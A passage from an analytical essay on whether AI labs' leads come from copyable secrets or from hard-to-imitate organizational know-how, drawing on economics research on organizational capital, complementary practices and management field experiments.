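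The ranking does track some real differences between firms, however. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou read the annual reports of 100 randomly chosen firms, half from the top fifth of their industries on this measure and half from the bottom fifth. In the top group, 48% listed the loss of key personnel as a business risk, against 20% in the bottom group. Top firms also spent almost twice as much on information technology, relative to their assets, as bottom firms. The ranking's link with a survey score for management quality is weaker, with a t-statistic of 1.94, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Shares in high-ranked firms returned 4.6% a year more than shares in low-ranked ones, which Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou interpret as compensation for the risk that key people leave.

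Even a perfect record of useful spending would not be enough to calculate what organizational capital is worth to shareholders, because part of the return goes to staff. In a later paper, Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou argue that any valuation needs a model of how owners and key talent divide the return.

The alternative is to treat organizational capital as a residual. Atkeson and Kehoe found that payments to labor made up 72.9% of US manufacturing output from 1959 to 1999 and payments to physical capital 18.4%. That leaves 8.7%, of which their model attributes about 4% of output to organizational capital. The 8.7% is sensitive to the assumption that investors require a return of 5.7% a year. If they require 8%, it falls to 5.1%, and at 11.25% it disappears. The estimate for organizational capital has also changed between versions of the work, since Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou cite the 2005 version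 as finding 8% of output. Neither method is precise enough to measure one AI lab's know-how, so it is more useful to ask what kind of knowledge each particular thing a lab knows is.

### Four questions to ask about a piece of knowledge

1. Can it be written down, or does it already exist as a file? If so, a thief can take it.
2. Can one person carry it? If so, a rival can get it by hiring that person.
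3. Does it work elsewhere, with other staff, other chips and other software?
4. Does it take a long time to rebuild, even for a competent rival that has all the lab's files on the subject?

The last question covers only the time after the rival has the files, because discovering a trick and using it can take very different amounts of time. A lab may need a year to find a trick that a rival can apply in an afternoon. The answers for a pure secret are yes, yes, yes and no, while those for pure organizational capital are no, no, no and yes. Most of what a lab knows falls between the two, as the table suggests. The table's entries are judgments, and the reasons follow.

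| Item | Written down? | One person can carry it? | Works elsewhere? | Slow to rebuild? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate schedule | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Training codebase | Yes | Yes, as files | Poorly without changes | Somewhat |
| Curated dataset | Yes | Yes, as files | Mostly | No |
| Log of failed experiments | Mostly | Yes, as files | In part | Somewhat |
| Senior researcher's judgment | Very little | Yes | In part | Yes |
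| Habit of dropping projects on evidence | Only the rule | No | Only if staff trust it | Yes |

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model the company trained from scratch, gives enough detail to apply these questions to real examples. One example is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. The company raised it over the first 12 billion tokens, then lowered it along a smooth curve from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. It chose a final rate of a tenth of the peak, rather than the more common hundredth, because the model then did better after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practices on tasks and gets feedback. An outsider can copy this schedule in a minute. It is the closest item on the list to a pure secret, but not entirely one, because whether it helps depends on how closely the outsider's reinforcement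 learning resembles Microsoft's.

A codebase also consists of files, but it fits the organization that wrote it. Microsoft AI compared two layouts for a model that divides some of its layers into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. One version with experts in every layer was 3% more efficient than the layout the company chose when measured in calculations, but 18% less efficient when measured in training time on the company's own system. A rival with different software might rightly make the opposite choice. The company also used a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) from OpenAI because it was easier to fit into the company's existing tools, even though the company had seen some gains from its own tokenizers.

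A thief would also need someone who knows the code. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after just over a year, said its code mixes libraries by veterans with ten years at Google and throwaway notebooks by new PhDs, with no enforced common style. OpenAI's engineers know which parts to trust. A rival could work this out from the files, but it would take time.

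The dataset is closer to a secret than it first appears, because thirty trillion tokens of text would fit on a few large hard drives and be useful to almost any developer. Microsoft AI withholds the full list of its sources, partly for competitive reasons, but it publishes the proportions: 54.6% code, 15.8% science and engineering, 14.9% general web text, 5.4% mathematics and small amounts of everything else. Its researchers found these proportions by training several thousand small models on different mixtures, and a reader can use the result without repeating that work.

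The reader still doesn't gain the ability to find the next mixture, and the same report shows why that is difficult. In an earlier generation, the researchers compared a mixture rich in science with one that was about half code, and the science mixture did better on science tests in small models. They then trained two larger models on about 20 trillion tokens each, and the code mixture overtook the science mixture on the same tests midway through. The researchers suspect the cause was two science sources that contained many near-copies of the same text. These sources made up 11.8% of the science mixture and 0.3% of the code mixture, and they seem to have helped small models more than large ones. Someone who stole the team's notes before the larger runs finished would have learned the wrong answer. The team later changed how it tests mixtures.

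Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, expects datasets to become less of an advantage. According to the summary in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he argues that much proprietary data comes from human work, such as surveys and case studies, that AI can now repeat cheaply for a competitor. He makes an exception for data that customers entrust to a company to use on their behalf.

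A log of failed experiments saves a rival from repeating them only if the same methods would also fail in the rival's setup. Microsoft AI found that the best way to spread work evenly among a model's experts depended on whether each expert had a limit on how many tokens it could take. An entry that reads "method B lost" may therefore be true only with the limit. People who ran the experiment may remember that detail, but an outsider would need it in the log. Logs vary a great deal in how much of this detail they include, and a thorough one is worth much more to a thief.

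Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou's model best fits a senior researcher's judgment. That judgment lets someone look at an odd training curve and say that the run will recover, or guess which of forty proposals should get the chips. Very little of it is written down, but one person can take it to another employer. Some of it won't be useful there, because it includes knowing whose results to believe. A simple division between secrets and know-how handles this judgment badly, because it is neither a discrete secret nor something the organization owns.

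The habit of dropping projects when the evidence goes against them is the clearest example of organizational capital. Microsoft's AI chief described the rule publicly in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026), writing that the company works "in small teams with falsifiable goals over short time periods". A rival gains almost nothing from reading this, because people will report that their own project has failed only if they expect to be treated well afterwards, and they learn what to expect by watching what happens to others. Gibbons and Henderson call such understandings relational contracts, meaning shared expectations so rooted in the details of a relationship that no court could enforce them. Their examples are Nordstrom, which for years asked its sales staff to use good judgment in all situations, and Toyota, which asks production workers to keep improving the process. These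 instructions were not secret, but they are not much use without the shared expectations behind them.

The test covers only one item at a time, while a lab's efficiency may come from a large collection of them. Arize, which sells tools for AI developers, reports in its summary of the Microsoft paper that small improvements over four generations of the design made the last one 69% more efficient than the first. If each improvement raised efficiency by 3%, that would take about 18 of them. Each might count as a secret, but an employee who left with three would bring the new employer a gain of only about 9%, and some of those three might not work without the others. Such improvements are unlike Amodei's secrets worth $100 million each. A large collection protects a lab much better against one person's departure than against theft, because a thief who copied every file could still get all 18.

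### What people who build models say

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was leading the company's post-training (the tuning that turns a raw model into a product) in May 2024, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether better post-training was a moat. Schulman said it was something of one, because the work is complex, needs many skilled people and requires "a lot of tacit knowledge and organizational knowledge". He said other companies could not set it up immediately.

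In the same answer, Schulman said a smaller company can get around the moat by training on a stronger model's outputs or using that model as a judge. He thought this "catches you up to a large extent". His claims about the moat and about catching up can both be true, but he didn't quantify either effect.

*Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an essay in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, gives the fullest account of the organizational part. Lambert is a researcher who worked on Tülu 3, a post-training project at the nonprofit institute Ai2, and he draws on his own experience and on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier labs. His main recommendation is to keep the core modeling team small as the company grows. Many people can collect data or write evaluations in parallel, but somebody has to decide which improvements go into the final model,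 and in pretraining they can do this for only a few large runs a year. Lambert thinks this step can't be spread over a bigger team.

He also thinks that information has to flow upward. The people training the models are the first to find out what is possible, and a director who insists on a technical choice that their experiments contradict will often be wrong. Other failures are political, as when teams force their way into an important project or managers add someone's work to the model so that the person has a contribution to show. An organization can do a lot of good research and still fail through "not being able to put it together". This ability to combine research could not be a secret in the sense of the test, even if every individual piece of research were one.

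This advice is plausible, but the evidence that it explains success is partly circular. Interconnects infers from the pace of releases that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google have a healthy culture, and from Meta's slow releases that it was still looking for one. Releases used as evidence of good culture can't also show that culture causes good releases. Readers also can't check the private conversations, and leaders of successful labs have reason to believe that their management matters.

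French-Owen's account suggests that a lab can grow at a pace that would be ruinous under Prescott and Visscher's model. According to Willison, OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people while French-Owen was there, and after little more than a year he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. If the company's lead had rested on managers' knowledge of the whole staff, it should have suffered badly. One explanation is that the main models were trained by a small, stable group, as Lambert recommends. French-Owen's description of training fits either account of a lead. Most ideas start as small experiments, and the promising ones go into a bigger run, which becomes a huge distributed engineering effort with unexpected edge cases.

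Insiders also describe different ways of working at different labs. The OpenAI that French-Owen describes often did without conventional roadmaps, as Gizmodo reports, and let popular social media posts influence its plans. Suleyman says Microsoft measures and documents everything. Both descriptions may be accurate, and OpenAI was the more successful lab. So either very different practices can work equally well, or some of the practices insiders describe have little to do with the result. Suleyman's account ends with an invitation to apply for a job, so it may be partly advertising. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman makes a similar but more modest point that few executives would dispute about any company, which is that being great at writing code isn't enough without the team and the culture.

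Some insiders' remarks support the secrets account. James Betker wrote, after nearly a year at OpenAI, that models trained for long enough on the same data end up in about the same place. Willison (2024) quotes his conclusion that a model's behavior is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and that everything else is a means of delivering compute efficiently. If so, much of what distinguishes one lab's model from another's is data that could be copied as a file. But Betker was describing where models end up, and a lab that gets there with a third of the compute still has an advantage. Ross Taylor, a former Meta researcher, told Interconnects that the best public work on reasoning models had been simple tweaks to a known algorithm, such as changing how it treats answers that run too long. Such tweaks are easy to copy, but finding them takes compute. Taylor said most of the other public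 work had been unhelpful because the researchers lacked the compute to see what mattered.

Schulman made a similar point in a later interview. TeamDay's summary of it, *John Schulman*, quotes him as saying that "with full hindsight" a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019, three or four years before OpenAI did. On this view, the field lacked knowledge of what to do, and a small team with that knowledge would not have needed much of an organization. But full hindsight includes years of results from many groups, far more than a few lines of code.

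Insiders can reliably describe what the work involves, including which steps take many people, where projects get stuck and what new staff struggle to learn. They are less reliable on how much of a lead any of this explains, because most have worked at one or two labs and nobody has seen the same lab run with the same chips and a different culture. Confidentiality also biases public accounts. An employee can talk freely about teamwork and meetings but may be sued for describing a valuable algorithm, so these accounts would be full of organizational know-how even if secrets mattered more.

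Lambert's figures for Tülu 3 are more useful than most general advice because they separate finding a method from repeating it. Interconnects reports that a team of more than 20 people worked from mid-July to late November 2024, used between 100 and 600 chips at a time and evaluated about 1,000 versions of the model. Lambert estimates that a team that had been doing such work all year would have finished about a month sooner. Now that Ai2 has published its methods, he thinks two to four focused engineers could apply them. By his estimates, continuity would have saved about a month, while full documentation cuts the team by at least four-fifths. This supports the secrets account, though Tülu 3 was a modest project with about ten target evaluations, compared with hundreds at a frontier lab, where Lambert says good practice is far from settled.

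## Why rivals fail to copy practices they can see

Productivity gaps between firms would soon close if rivals could copy every practice as easily as engineers can now repeat Ai2's work on Tülu 3. Gibbons and Henderson collect four reasons why the gaps persist. Managers at a weaker firm may not know that they are behind, may not know what to do about it, may have no incentive to act, or may try hard and still fail to get the organization to change. A leading AI lab that falls behind can hardly overlook it, since public tests rank models soon after release, and every leading lab has a reason to catch up. If know-how protects a lab's lead, it must be because rivals can't tell what to copy or can't make the copy work.

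### When nobody knows what works

Lippman and Rumelt (1982) showed in *Uncertain Imitability* that lasting differences in profit can arise without monopoly power or size advantages. In their model, firms enter an industry one after another and learn how efficient they are only after entering. Suppose a new brickworks costs $10 million to build, and one in ten turns out to be worth $80 million while the rest are worthless. A new brickworks is worth $8 million on average, so nobody builds another, even though the owner of a successful one is $70 million ahead.

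Newcomers would copy the lucky brickworks if they could tell what made it good, but even its owner may not know. Economists call this uncertainty causal ambiguity. It protects the owner best when nobody in the firm understands the cause, because a rival could hire anyone who did. But an owner who doesn't know why the first plant works can't count on building a second one that is as good.

Lippman and Rumelt assume this ignorance and don't explain where it comes from. Klein (2012) writes in *Why Do Firms Differ?* that their paper had little impact on the economists it was meant for but became a foundation of research on business strategy. Gibbons and Henderson describe a later study in that field, which found that workers at the more innovative of four steel-finishing plants talked more to one another across the shop floor. A visitor could easily see them talking but would find it much harder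 to tell which conversations mattered.

*Causal Ambiguity, Complexity, and Capability-Based Advantage* presents a formal model in which a rival learns by watching, and finds that causal ambiguity is necessary but not sufficient for a lasting advantage in capability. One way around the ambiguity is to copy everything, including the practices that don't matter.

### Practices that only work together

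Suppose a rival has a 95% chance of copying each of a leader's practices correctly. Its chance of copying all of them correctly is 77% if there are 5 practices (0.95⁵), but only 8% if there are 50 (0.95⁵⁰). The number of practices matters only if they interact. If each one adds to output separately, the rival loses about 5% of the benefit on average, whether there are 5 practices or 50. If a single mistake eliminates the entire benefit, a rival with 50 practices to copy fails 92% of the time. Most firms are probably between these two extremes.

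Two practices are complementary when each is worth more with the other in place. Gibbons and Henderson take this idea from the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts and use it to explain why a firm can know what to do and still fail. Suppose a brickworks could let its workers stop the kiln when they notice a fault, and could pay them for quality instead of the number of bricks. The table gives its profit under each combination.

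| | Pay by the brick | Pay for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Workers can't stop the kiln | 100 | 97 |
| Workers can stop the kiln | 95 | 120 |

A rival can see both of the leader's practices, but it gives up on each if it tries them one at a time. It lets workers stop the kiln, sees its profit fall by 5 and drops the idea. It then pays for quality, loses 3 and drops that too. Adopting both together would have raised profit by 20, but its managers might reasonably conclude that the leader succeeds for some other reason.

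Evidence from real factories is consistent with this but mostly correlational. Gibbons and Henderson cite work by Casey Ichniowski, Kathryn Shaw and Giovanna Prennushi, who found that modern work practices are most strongly associated with higher productivity when plants adopt them as a bundle. The bundle may raise productivity, or good managers may adopt whole bundles and would have done well anyway. Field experiments on management can better distinguish between these explanations.

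### Searching among combinations

A rival can test all four combinations of two yes-or-no choices, but 50 such choices have 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion. If the choices don't interact, 50 tests are enough to find the best combination, so the difficulty comes from the interactions rather than the number of choices. Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, showed that finding the best combination of interacting choices is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

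Firms therefore tend to search step by step, making a small change and keeping it if results improve. Researchers picture this as climbing a landscape where each location is a combination of practices and its height is how well that combination performs. Interactions between practices make the landscape rugged, with many peaks of different heights, and a firm that only walks uphill stops at the first peak it reaches. The brickworks earning 100 is on such a peak. In the model from *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, the peak a firm finds depends on where it began, so its form at founding has a lasting effect. If managers also learn mainly from what they have tried, an early difference between two firms can grow.

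Rivkin's model leaves out every barrier to copying except complexity. In the model, firms that improve step by step soon get stuck with a weak strategy that no small change would improve, and firms that try to copy a leader's whole strategy suffer large penalties for small errors. The model shows that complexity alone can be enough to protect a strategy that rivals can see, but it can't show how many real strategies are that complex.

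Later simulations suggest that the advice to copy as much as possible does not always hold. Csaszar and Siggelkow (2010), in *How Much to Copy?*, found that when practices interact, the way of imitating a similar firm that works best over a long period works worst over a short one. Even a poor copy can help a firm by pushing it out of its old habits. But Posen and Martignoni (2018), in *Revisiting the imitation assumption*, argue that imitation can widen the gaps between firms because it changes what the imitator later learns from its own experience.

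Complexity can hurt the leader as well. An AI lab has to repeat its own success in every new model, often with new chips and many new staff. Suppose it reproduces each of its own practices correctly with probability 0.995, because its people know the details, while a rival manages 0.95. If one mistake ruins the result, their chances are:

| Number of practices | Leader repeats its success | Rival copies it |
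|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 77% |
| 50 | 78% | 8% |
| 500 | 8% | Almost zero |

The leader's advantage is largest in the middle row. Rivkin's simulation in *Reproducing Knowledge* shows the same pattern. Rivals can copy a simple strategy, and even the leader can't reliably repeat a very intricate one. The leader can repeat a strategy that rivals can't copy only when it is moderately complex. To last through many models, a lab's lead would need to rest on moderately complex practices.

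### Time and prior knowledge

A rival that knows what to build may still be unable to build it quickly. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, give the example of an English lord whose lawn needed good soil, seed, water and mowing, kept up for five centuries. They call this problem time-compression diseconomies, meaning that spending at a steady rate for two years builds more know-how than spending at twice that rate for one year.

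For example, suppose the know-how a firm gains each year is proportional to the square root of its spending. If it spends $100 million a year for two years, it gains 10 units each year, or 20 in total. If it spends the same $200 million in one year, it gains only about 14. To gain 20 units in one year, it would have to spend $400 million, twice the total cost of the slower program.

Companies can often speed up physical investment without raising its cost. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, studied 459 oil and gas projects and found that going faster would have raised costs in only 12% of them. On average, finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million. But these estimates describe modest changes from the speeds companies chose, and a rival trying to do five years' work in one may face very different costs. Oil and gas projects are also a poor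 guide to the cost of speeding up a research team's work.

AI labs can speed up some of the work by running experiments in parallel on more chips, but they have less room to speed up a series of large runs in which each run determines what to try in the next. Dierickx and Cool also warn that a lead is extremely hard to sustain when know-how goes out of date quickly and is expensive to build in a hurry. In a field where methods improve severalfold a year, a follower can skip much of what the leader learned.

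A rival's ability to learn from outside, which Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal named absorptive capacity, also depends on what it already knows. Gibbons and Henderson give the drug industry as an example. Until the 1980s, companies injected hundreds of compounds into rats or dogs and looked for useful effects. When university biologists began to explain how diseases worked, companies could instead look for a compound that blocked a particular enzyme. But reading the journals wasn't enough to keep up. Firms such as Merck found that their scientists had to do leading research themselves, partly because that got them into the conferences and informal discussions where people explained what was going on.

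A lack of absorptive capacity can explain why newcomers struggle to reach the frontier, but it does little to explain why one frontier lab would lead the others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have people who can understand a rival's method from a brief description.

### Promises that nobody can write down

Every worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to report a problem, and if the supervisor can't solve it quickly, the whole line may stop. Any carmaker can install a cord, but workers will use it only if they expect not to be punished for a costly stop, and managers will tolerate the cord only if they expect workers not to stop the line for a rest. Gibbons and Henderson note that despite more than 300 books and thousands of articles about Toyota, many carmakers seemed to have great difficulty imitating it until shortly before 2012.

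Game theory gives a condition for when such an understanding can last. Let C be what the firm earns each year while it keeps its word, D what it earns in the year it breaks it and P what it earns each year afterwards, once workers stop cooperating. If r is the interest rate at which the firm discounts later earnings, keeping its word pays when

r ≤ (C − P) / (D − C)

Suppose a plant earns $100 million a year with its workers' help, having promised not to use their suggestions to cut jobs. Breaking the promise would raise earnings to $150 million for one year but reduce them to $60 million a year after that. The plant would gain $50 million once and then lose $40 million a year, so keeping the promise is more profitable at any interest rate below 40/50, or 80 percent, which includes any ordinary rate. The promise breaks down if managers think the plant will probably close within the year,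 because the later losses would then probably never occur.

The condition covers credibility, or whether workers should believe the promise. Gibbons and Henderson think the parties may also understand the promise differently, a problem they call clarity. Their example is the investment bank First Boston after Credit Suisse bought it. For two years the whole industry did badly, and the bankers got bonuses that were low but similar to those elsewhere. In the third year the bank did better than before but worse than its competitors, and its bonuses were likewise higher than before but lower than theirs. The bankers protested that bonuses were supposed to match the market, and the Swiss answered that they were supposed to reward performance. Both rules would have produced the same bonuses in the first two years, so nobody had a reason to notice the disagreement.

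A rival that copies a practice like Toyota's can find out what people are supposed to do, but how the original firm treats them when something goes wrong is harder to learn because it comes up less often. The same rule about dropping failed projects may therefore work at one AI lab and not at another.

### Removing training innovations one at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests whether the parts of model training complement one another, using a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. The researchers replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. It needed 1.44 times as much with an older way of tracking word order, 1.87 times as much with the step that rescales signals between layers moved back to its earlier position, and 1.17 times as much with an older formula inside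 the layers. Multiplying these factors together with those for smaller changes gives 3.55. But when the researchers reverted all these parts at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute.

When practices are complements, the losses from dropping each one alone add up to more than the loss from dropping them together. In the brickworks that earns 120, dropping quality pay costs 25 and dropping the right to stop the kiln costs 23, a total of 48, but dropping both costs only 20. If the two practices did the same job, each could make up for the loss of the other, so dropping both would cost more than the separate losses combined. An analogy from the research is a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T.

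Taken at face value, the figures include the kind of setback that makes a lab copying one practice at a time give up. The fully old model needs 1.33 times the compute of the fully modern one, but a model that is modern except for the old rescaling step needs 1.87 times. A lab that started with the old design and updated everything except that step would need more compute than before.

However, the result depends heavily on the method. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, whereas the separate factors come from individual training runs. Measuring the combined change with individual runs too gives a factor of 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55, and the trap disappears. The paper also compares a predicted gain of 21.7 with a measured 7.9 for the whole move from the older LSTM design to the modern transformer. This is mostly the same discrepancy, since both numbers include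 a factor of about six for leaving the LSTM.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, looked for interactions between larger pieces. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained a small model with each of the 49 combinations. A formula that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset explains 88% of the variation in test scores. The other 12% includes random noise, because they trained each combination only once. The same kind of formula explains only 51% of the variation among the four brickworks, so recipes and data interact far less than the two practices at the brickworks.

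Better data and better recipes don't quite work independently, though. At a slightly larger scale, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes 3.7 times, which would multiply to 44, but the measured joint gain was only about 15 (a factor of 1.57 a year for six years). If Patel and Han measured each gain with the other part held at its 2019 version, the shortfall means the improvements overlap; if they held it at its 2025 version, the shortfall means the improvements are complementary.

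Both studies also test components that were already widely used. Developers adopt a published component when it works in their own models, so the popular ones are likely those that interact least with the rest of a model. The components a frontier lab keeps private haven't gone through that selection and may interact more.

### When the missing complement is compute

The value of a method can also depend on how much compute the lab has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at one level of accuracy and 29 times at a stricter one. Extrapolated to the amounts of compute used in 2017, the advantage is about 77 times. The paper estimates that better methods give a total gain of 3,360 times at 2023 levels of compute, but this extrapolation is fragile, since a 25% change in the gap between the two designs' scaling slopes moves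 it to anywhere from 485 to 35,860. In every version, most of the gain comes from the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, and the value of both depends on scale.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that designs with many small expert networks also belong on the list. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives them a fixed 2x gain, while two other studies estimate 7x at 10²² calculations and 20x at 10²⁰. These estimates conflict, but both studies find that the advantage grows with compute. Filtering the training data may help small models but hold back large ones. Testing only small models can therefore mislead a lab, as it misled Microsoft AI about its data mixtures.

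Reinforcement learning is probably the most important example. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning began to work on language models partly because the underlying models had become good enough to earn some reward without special help. Suppose a model gets 64 attempts at a problem. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has a 0.6% chance of solving the problem even once, and training has almost nothing to reinforce. If it succeeds once in 20, the chance is 96%. A lab that tried the same method on the weaker model would have concluded that it didn't work.

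These dependencies protect a leader from rivals with few chips, but much less from rivals with as many as the leader. Forethought points out that a method whose advantage grows with compute becomes easier to notice as compute increases. By now even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a margin any well-funded lab would notice.

### Why training may be easier to copy than a factory

A skeptic can reply that the theories of failed copying describe organizations that can't run controlled experiments. A carmaker can't rerun last year with different pay rules, but an AI lab can train the same small model twice with one difference and compare the results. The final experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* took three days on eight chips. Fifty components form only 1,225 pairs, so a frontier lab could test every pair on small models and find any two that work only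 together, rather than having to search one change at a time.

Rivals may also need to copy only a few things. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most gains in training efficiency might come from better data, and that a handful of scale-dependent changes might account for much of the measured progress. A rival that had the data and knew those changes would get most of the benefit, even if it got some of the smaller tweaks wrong.

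The reply is strong for the early stage of training, but even there, cheap experiments don't remove all the ambiguity. Researchers eventually found that SGD, a standard rule for adjusting a model's weights, can work almost as well for transformers as a newer rule called Adam if the settings are right. They had long believed that SGD was inherently much worse for transformers. The best settings depended on how many examples the model processed at once, so a fair test of SGD had to vary both the settings and the number of examples.

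Leading labs have misread their own experiments too. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a formula for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Two years later, DeepMind showed that developers should increase both in equal proportion. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the earlier formula was wrong partly because its evidence came from small models, and following it at 2023 levels of compute would have wasted nearly three-quarters of a training budget. This causal ambiguity delayed the discovery, but it gave DeepMind almost no protection from imitators afterward because the correction can be stated in one sentence.

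The skeptic has less evidence about later training. Reinforcement learning follows many choices about data and earlier training, so, as Forethought notes, an experiment would have to account for many more variables. Nobody has published a study that removes a frontier lab's post-training methods one at a time and compares their separate effects with their combined effect. A lab can measure in days whether a component works, but it may need several generations of models to learn whether its way of choosing projects works. By then its staff, chips and rivals have all changed, and identifying what made the difference is nearly as hard as it would be in a car plant.

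## Rebuilding good practice in another organization

Theories of failed copying explain why a weak firm might stay weak, but not whether better practices would make it more productive or whether anyone could introduce them. Economists have tested both by changing how some firms work and comparing them with similar firms that carried on as before. If outsiders can introduce good practices in a few months, a lab's know-how is unlikely to protect its lead from imitation for long.

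### Giving management a score

The World Management Survey measures management through interviews with plant managers. Interviewers ask open questions, because a manager who hears a list of options may pick the one that sounds best. In an example from *International Data on Measuring Management Practices*, the interviewer asks how the manager monitors production, then what measures the plant uses, then whether a visitor walking around could tell how each person was performing. The interviewer keeps asking until the answers justify a score from 1 to 5, and does this for about 18 practices. Managers don't know that anyone is scoring them, and interviewers don't know how well the firm is doing. Bloom and Lemos, reviewing a decade of this work, estimate that management practices account for about a quarter of productivity gaps within and between countries.

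The US Census Bureau surveys factories about their management practices, and they must answer by law. *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the 2010 and 2015 waves, each covering about 35,000 plants. Sixteen questions cover monitoring, targets and incentives. Each answer earns between 0 and 1, and the plant's score is the average. On promoting managers, for example, a plant gets a 1 if it goes solely by performance and ability and a 0 if it goes mainly by tenure or family connections. In the 2010 wave, 18% of plants scored at least 0.75 and 27% scored below 0.5. The earlier estimate that management accounts for about a fifth of the productivity spread, almost twice the share of information technology, comes from this survey.

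About 40% of the variation in scores is between plants of the same firm. A head office can find out what its best plant does and order the others to do it, so secrecy can't explain these differences. Some of them may be sensible, since a bonus scheme that suits a steel mill may not suit a bakery. Scores vary more within large firms than within small ones, mostly because large firms' plants are spread over more places and industries.

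Both surveys cover only practices that an outsider can ask about. They would miss an unwritten understanding about what happens to a worker who stops the production line, and know-how of this kind may explain some of the remaining gap. The scores also don't show whether the practices raise productivity, since a productive firm can better afford managers who track everything. Bloom and colleagues found that plants that adopted more of the practices also became more productive, but a good new boss could have caused both changes.

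Large new factories provide better evidence. When a company chooses between two counties for a big plant, the county that narrowly loses shows roughly what would have happened in the winning county without the plant. Existing plants in the winning counties improved their management scores, but only in industries that often exchange managers with the new plant's industry, so having an excellent factory nearby doesn't seem to have been enough.

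### Consultants in Indian weaving firms

In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) tested causation directly by giving free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants near Mumbai. The experiment began in 2008 and covered 28 plants in 17 family-owned firms, which averaged about 270 employees each. An international consulting firm listed 38 practices standard in American, European and Japanese factories. Its consultants spent a month in every plant in the trial, diagnosing problems and recommending changes. The treatment plants then got four more months of help making the changes.

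Many plants already collected the data they needed but didn't use it. Before the trial, 93% of the treatment plants recorded quality defects, but only 29% monitored them daily and none had a standard way to analyze the records and act on them. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports that adoption of the 38 practices rose by 38 percentage points in the treatment plants and by 12 points in the control plants, which got only the month of diagnosis and advice. Average adoption didn't change in more than 100 other plants around Mumbai.

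Output in the treated group rose 9.4% and total factor productivity rose 16.6% compared with the control group. Profits rose by an estimated $325,000 a year per plant. Innovation Growth Lab puts the commercial price of the consulting at around $250,000, so a plant that paid full price would have recovered it within a year. The firms had apparently passed up this profit for years, and Bloom, Eifert and colleagues think the main reason was a lack of information about the practices and their value.

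The experiment shows that good practice causes productivity and that outsiders can install it quickly. But a gain of 16.6% is small compared with the 5-to-1 ratio between India's more and less productive plants. On a logarithmic scale, the gain equals about a tenth of that gap and about a quarter of the 1.92-to-1 gap in the United States. The treated plants still used only 60% of the practices at the end, so full adoption might have raised productivity more.

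The consultants went back in 2017. The treated plants, which had gone from using 25% of the practices to 60%, had slipped to 46%. The control plants, which had gone from 28% to 40%, had slipped to 32%. The gains therefore shrank by about 6% a year in the treated plants and about 13% in the control plants, both slower than the 15% a year that Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou assume for organizational capital. Bloom and colleagues suggest that large bundles of complementary practices may be more stable than small ones, but with so few plants, the difference between the two rates could be chance.

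In the treated plants, the arrival of a new plant manager accounted for well over half of the abandoned practices. Practices with quick, visible results, such as recording defects by type and preventive maintenance, survived best. Every treated plant improved during the experiment and slipped afterward, so none began the continuous improvement Toyota is known for. Even so, Bloom and colleagues estimate that worker productivity was about 35% higher in the treated firms than in the control firms. They inferred this from looms per employee because they could not afford to measure output again.

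The practices spread well inside firms. By 2017 the treated firms' other plants, which had received no consulting, scored as high as the treated plants because the owners had copied the changes to them. Few practices demonstrably spread from one firm in the study to another, although the firms competed in the same area and none of the practices required secret knowledge. No control firm said it had learned from a treated one.

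### Training and machines in postwar Italy

During the 1950s, under the Marshall Plan, the United States offered Italian firms study trips for their managers to American companies and subsidized loans for modern American machines. After firms had applied, an unexpected budget cut restricted the program to five provinces. Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, compared participating firms with similar applicants that the cut excluded.

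Italian firms that sent managers to America became 15% more productive within a year, relative to the excluded applicants, and 49% more productive over 15 years. In that time 90% of them survived, against 68% of the comparison group. Firms that got only machines improved for about ten years, but in the long run they did no better than firms without the machines. Firms that both sent managers and got machines gained more than the two separate effects combined. A company that enters AI by buying chips is a little like a firm that got only machines, except that it can keep buying newer chips every year.

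The trained firms' rivals gained very little. Giorcelli's summary of the research in Microeconomic Insights, *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*, gives one likely reason, which is that 88% of the managers who made the trip still worked for the same firm 15 years later. Low turnover may also explain why the Italian gains grew while Indian plants dropped many of their new practices, often after a change of manager. AI researchers change employers much more often, so the Italian result probably overstates how well know-how stays inside a lab.

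### Workers with a reason to resist

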